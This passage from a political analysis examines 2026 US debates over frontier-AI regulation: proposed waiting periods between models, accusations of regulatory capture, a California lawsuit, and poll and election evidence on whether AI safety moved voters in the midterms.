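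The wait slows a feedback loop in which each better model speeds up the research that produces the next. If a company took six months between models and could do nothing useful during a 60-to-90-day wait, each round would take a third to a half longer. In practice the delay would be smaller, because the company would keep using the older model. Outsiders would have those weeks to look for problems before the new model influenced its successor.

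Anthropic adopted a 14-day version at once and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than what Amodei wants the law to require. The gap gives a rough idea of how much the company thinks it can slow down on its own.

Twelve days earlier, California's agency had recommended a cap on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's proposed wait has the same target but is easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a date more easily than the share of a company's research done by its AI. His proposal is also meant for Congress. A state that imposed the wait alone would give companies a reason to move the work elsewhere.

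Reports of the reaction differ. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative National Review, described "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", while *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Both can be true, because the chilly reception was mostly in Washington. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had already reported that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" there. In September, Newsom had argued for acting by citing AI chief executives "begging for regulation". By the end of the year, a candidate would have more reason to be careful with that argument.

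### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He had made versions of this charge since September. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, recounts that on the night of Amodei's first essay Sacks answered, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier", and told the companies to stop pretending they needed permission. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, took this reply as settling the matter.

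Sacks was right that no law stopped Anthropic from slowing down, as the company showed by delaying its next model. But a company that slows down alone may simply lose customers to a rival, and an agreement among rivals to slow down could break antitrust law.

In October Sacks wrote that a safety bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies, but said the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

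This is Sacks's best argument. The threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, and computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies. The remedy is a better threshold, such as one that adds a revenue test, as SB 53 does. OpenAI's Lehane also wanted the rules to reach only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, so Sacks and OpenAI held similar views on this point.

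Critics on the left were also suspicious of the AI companies, but they did not conclude that regulation was unnecessary. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) wondered whether the companies just wanted to "cement their market position".

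Amodei had acknowledged in September that advocating regulation got Anthropic accused of seeking regulatory capture. The details of his plan only partly rebut the charge. A waiting period that applies to every company slows the leader but also helps it stay ahead, so Karpf's worry about motive is legitimate. The power to block releases is harder to explain as self-interest, because Anthropic wanted to give it to a government that had already temporarily banned one of its models.

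### The lawsuit and the November report

On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The lawsuit is the best single piece of evidence against a cozy relationship between the state and the company, which had spent the fall praising California's laws.

The suit is weaker evidence about Newsom, because suits in the state's name normally come from the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor. It may also help Newsom's policy in a way his order could not, by giving companies more reason to hire a verifier voluntarily. Under SB 813, a court can take an audit into account when someone sues a developer, so an audit matters more to companies that expect more such suits.

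The agency's report came out two days after the suit. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) named both companies in its headline, although the report's recommendations don't single out either one. Parts of the report were close to positions the companies had already taken. OpenAI had written in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and both companies favored some form of mandatory outside assessment.

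But the companies wanted the federal government to hold these powers. Nothing they had endorsed in California let the state impose binding safety standards or switch off a model, so the state's recommendations on those two points went well beyond the industry's position.

Curi's claim therefore fits California's laws better than the state's plans. The laws are close to the companies' wishes largely because the Legislature removed what the industry most disliked before passing them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found a similar pattern across the states, where the strictest bills had failed by June 2026 while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. If the Legislature turns the November recommendations into bills in 2027, the companies' conduct in Massachusetts suggests that Anthropic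 would accept mandatory state testing and that OpenAI and Google would try to narrow it.

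## Whether AI moved voters in 2026

If Newsom issued the order to help a presidential campaign, he must have expected AI safety to win votes. Polls from the fall of 2026 found that large majorities were worried about AI but very few people ranked it as their top issue. On Election Day, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the midterms the first test of how voters felt about the AI race. Voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, but it is much less clear whether they rewarded anyone for supporting AI safety.

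### Worry about AI before and after the summer

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, starting six days after Newsom signed the order. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

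*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, found that about eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both. Slightly less than half said it about competing with China, which is the Trump administration's main argument against regulation.

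These answers are about goals, so although the poll is good evidence that people want the government to act, it is weak evidence that they want outside verifiers or a kill switch. A Republican who wants AI under human control, for example, may agree with Trump that a strong president is enough to keep it there.

The summer's alarm barely changed the overall level of worry. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 63 percent already held that view. But the parties may have moved apart. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. The June and September polls come from different organizations, so the exact change is uncertain, but one would expect a wider gap after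 Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and leading Democrats took them up.

Only 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but Democrats had gained little from this by September. On the issue, 23 percent trusted the Democratic Party more and 21 percent trusted the Republican Party more, a difference within the margin of error. The largest group, 39 percent, trusted neither.

### How few people put AI first

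AP-NORC did not rank AI against other issues. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites two October polls that did. In a New York Times/Siena poll, people could name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote. Fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th place, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as "the most important problem facing the US today".

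AI still ranked above some long-established issues. It was ahead of education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and ahead of crime, gun policy and racism in a Times/Siena poll of battleground states, where just under 1 percent of respondents put AI first.

The exit polls seem to contradict these numbers. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political groups active on AI, reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers crucial to their choice or a major influence on it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. The television networks have traditionally shared one exit poll, so these findings are probably not independent.

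Most of the difference comes from the questions, since a voter can call many things a major factor but can put only one first. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that 56 percent cited AI and data centers, but more cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

A rule that 80 percent of voters want can still change very few votes, as a hypothetical race shows. Suppose 1,000 people are split evenly between candidate A, who would require AI companies to have a kill switch, and candidate B, who would not. The requirement has the support of 800 of them, but only people who rank AI as their top issue will change their vote because of it. By the Reuters/Ipsos figure, that is 30 people. If they split on the requirement as the full 1,000 do, 24 favor it and 6 oppose it. Half of each group already supported the candidate they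 agree with, so 12 people switch to A, 3 switch to B, and A wins 509 to 491.

A position with 80 percent support gives A a 1.8-point lead. If only 0.5 percent of voters put AI first, as in the Times/Siena poll, the lead is about 0.3 points. If B also endorses the kill switch, nobody has a reason to change their vote and the lead disappears.

The true effect could be smaller, because the people most worried about AI may have supported A anyway. It could also be larger, because a voter's third-ranked issue can still decide a close choice, and polls that allow only one answer don't record it.

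### Four different worries

People have at least four different worries about AI, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others, but pollsters and candidates often treat AI as one issue.

Newsom's order is about catastrophic risk. The AP-NORC question about human control comes closest to measuring concern about this risk. At least one campaign raised this risk directly. Hashim and colleagues reported that an ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

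About as many people worry about AI's effect on jobs. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his work to self-driving trucks. A kill switch would not protect his job, because those trucks would be working as intended.

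Candidates of both parties campaigned on children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The usual remedies are rules for how consumer products are designed, such as the child safety bills Newsom signed on September 10. These rules have little to do with testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

Data centers are the most local concern about AI, and much of that concern is about money. In a Politico poll from early 2026, 37 percent of people said they would support a new data center in their area and 28 percent said they would oppose one. Support fell to 23 percent if the data center added $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12 percent if it added $50, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. More people named electricity costs as their biggest concern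 (29 percent) than job losses (21 percent).

By November, CBS News found "big majorities" of voters against having a data center in their community. The two polls had different respondents and questions, but opposition had very probably strengthened.

The 56 percent in the exit poll cannot count as support for Newsom's approach because the question combined AI with data centers. Someone who answered yes may have been thinking only of their electricity bill.

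### Data centers in both parties' campaigns

*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats ran anti-tech or anti-data center ads in more than 130 federal and governor's races. The party's House campaign committee also publishes messages online that it wants friendly outside groups to use. Hashim and colleagues reported that these messages mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key battleground races, often attacking Republicans for supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. By early October, technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime.

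Curi reported in September that Republican candidates for governor in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were also using dislike of data centers against their opponents. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania was an obvious target because he had once offered incentives to attract data centers, so the issue can hurt a 2028 contender as well as help one.

A Trump-backed super PAC also attacked Democrats for their ties to data centers. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election but cannot coordinate with a candidate.) The attack was odd because Trump himself supports data centers.

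When both parties attack data centers, voters who dislike the centers have less reason to prefer either party. The exit poll fits this. Most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. Opposition was so widespread, and Democrats did so well, that most opponents might have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

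### What decided the November 3 elections

WilmerHale's November 17 alert gives Democrats 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44. That count omits ten House seats and one Senate seat. Democrats also won most of the governor's races.

The broadest voter surveys point to causes other than AI for the Republicans' losses. The AP Voter Poll, which covered all 50 states, found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the economic issues that had helped elect Trump in 2024 hurt his party in 2026.

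The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim edits Transformer, which covers AI politics full time, and so had reason to find a bigger effect. WilmerHale called AI a "newly prominent issue", which describes what candidates talked about rather than what changed votes. The firm thought many factors had driven the results.

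Others thought AI had more influence on the results. Chow (2026) argued in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the wins at least partly to Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an issue can help a party by a point or less without deciding many seats in a landslide. AI may also have influenced votes indirectly. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. A voter who blames a data center for a high electricity bill may well tell a pollster that the top issue is the economy.

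### The data center ballot measures

Local ballot measures are the clearest evidence, because people voted on the issue itself. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, by Gage's count. Nearly 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions on large operators that want tax breaks.

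Even this evidence is limited, because places that hold such votes are not typical of the country. They usually have a project under way or organized opponents. None of the measures dealt with the safety of AI models, and a town could stop a data center without affecting how an AI company tests its models.

### Candidates backed by AI-related groups

The groups that spent money on AI in these elections had different aims:

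| Group | Aim | General-election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national framework instead of separate state laws | Its candidates lost all three competitive races that Gage lists; its wins came mostly in safe seats |
| Public First, Democratic arm | AI safety rules | Four candidates won, including Scott Wiener |
| Public First, Republican arm | AI safety rules | Four candidates lost; Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
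| Tomorrow Together | Defeat candidates close to the AI industry | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Make AI industry money "politically toxic" | All five targets lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Elect Republicans who favor AI | Its three Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa lost |

Leading the Future made its biggest bet on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

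The Democratic wave may explain some of the AI industry's defeats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that super PACs for the cryptocurrency and AI industries were undefeated in races they were always going to win, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losers. All three of Leading the Future's losing candidates on Gage's list were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The wave may also explain the perfect record of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, because nine of the ten people defeated were Republicans. The record shows 11 defeats because it counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted, twice.

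Public First offers a better comparison because it backed AI safety candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won and nearly all its Republicans lost. If voters had chosen mainly on AI safety, the Republicans should have done well too, so party clearly mattered more than AI. In one Florida race, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First.

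Representative Jimmy Gomez, the tenth person on the list of targets, is a partial exception. Guardrails Alliance opposed Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, and he lost in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, so the national wave cannot explain his defeat. The attack over AI may have contributed, but the result of one House race has too many local causes to prove that it did.

### From a midterm to a Democratic primary

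Most voters could choose by party in November, but they can't in the Democratic presidential primary, so other differences between the candidates, including those over AI, may count for more.

That would happen only if the contenders disagreed about AI. Because 76 percent of Democrats say AI is developing too fast, any serious candidate is likely to favor regulation. The race could then resemble the invented one in which A and B both want a kill switch. A candidate who was silent or close to the industry might lose votes, but supporting safety rules would not win many.

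But a crowded field gives small groups of voters more influence. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, describes the work of politics as "stitching together intense voters", however few they are. Hashim and colleagues point out that most voters have never put gun safety or abortion in their top five issues, but the people who care most about those issues can swing elections. Three percent of voters can't do much in a two-party landslide, but they could decide who finishes third among eight candidates. Early polls had Ocasio-Cortez and Buttigieg only a point apart.

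Little in the midterms tested the ideas in Newsom's order. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, is perhaps the closest test, but he won in San Francisco, one of the most Democratic cities in the country and a center of the AI industry. South Carolina matters more to a presidential candidate because of its early primary. Andrews's AI message there may have worked, but it was about data centers, which the order does not address.

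In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan reads the results more boldly, arguing that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. The polls show that voters want guardrails, but not that they elected Democrats for that reason.

Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge whether politicians managed to do anything about AI. That could be awkward for Newsom, because the first reports from California's verifiers probably won't be due until after the early primaries, so he may have little to show beyond the laws and orders themselves.

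Newsom may still have signed the order with the presidential race in mind, because he only had to believe that the issue would help him. Democratic strategists evidently believed that some AI issues would win votes, since they spent heavily on ads about them, but they focused mostly on data centers and the power of tech companies. Of the AI issues, the one Newsom chose has the least evidence that it wins votes.
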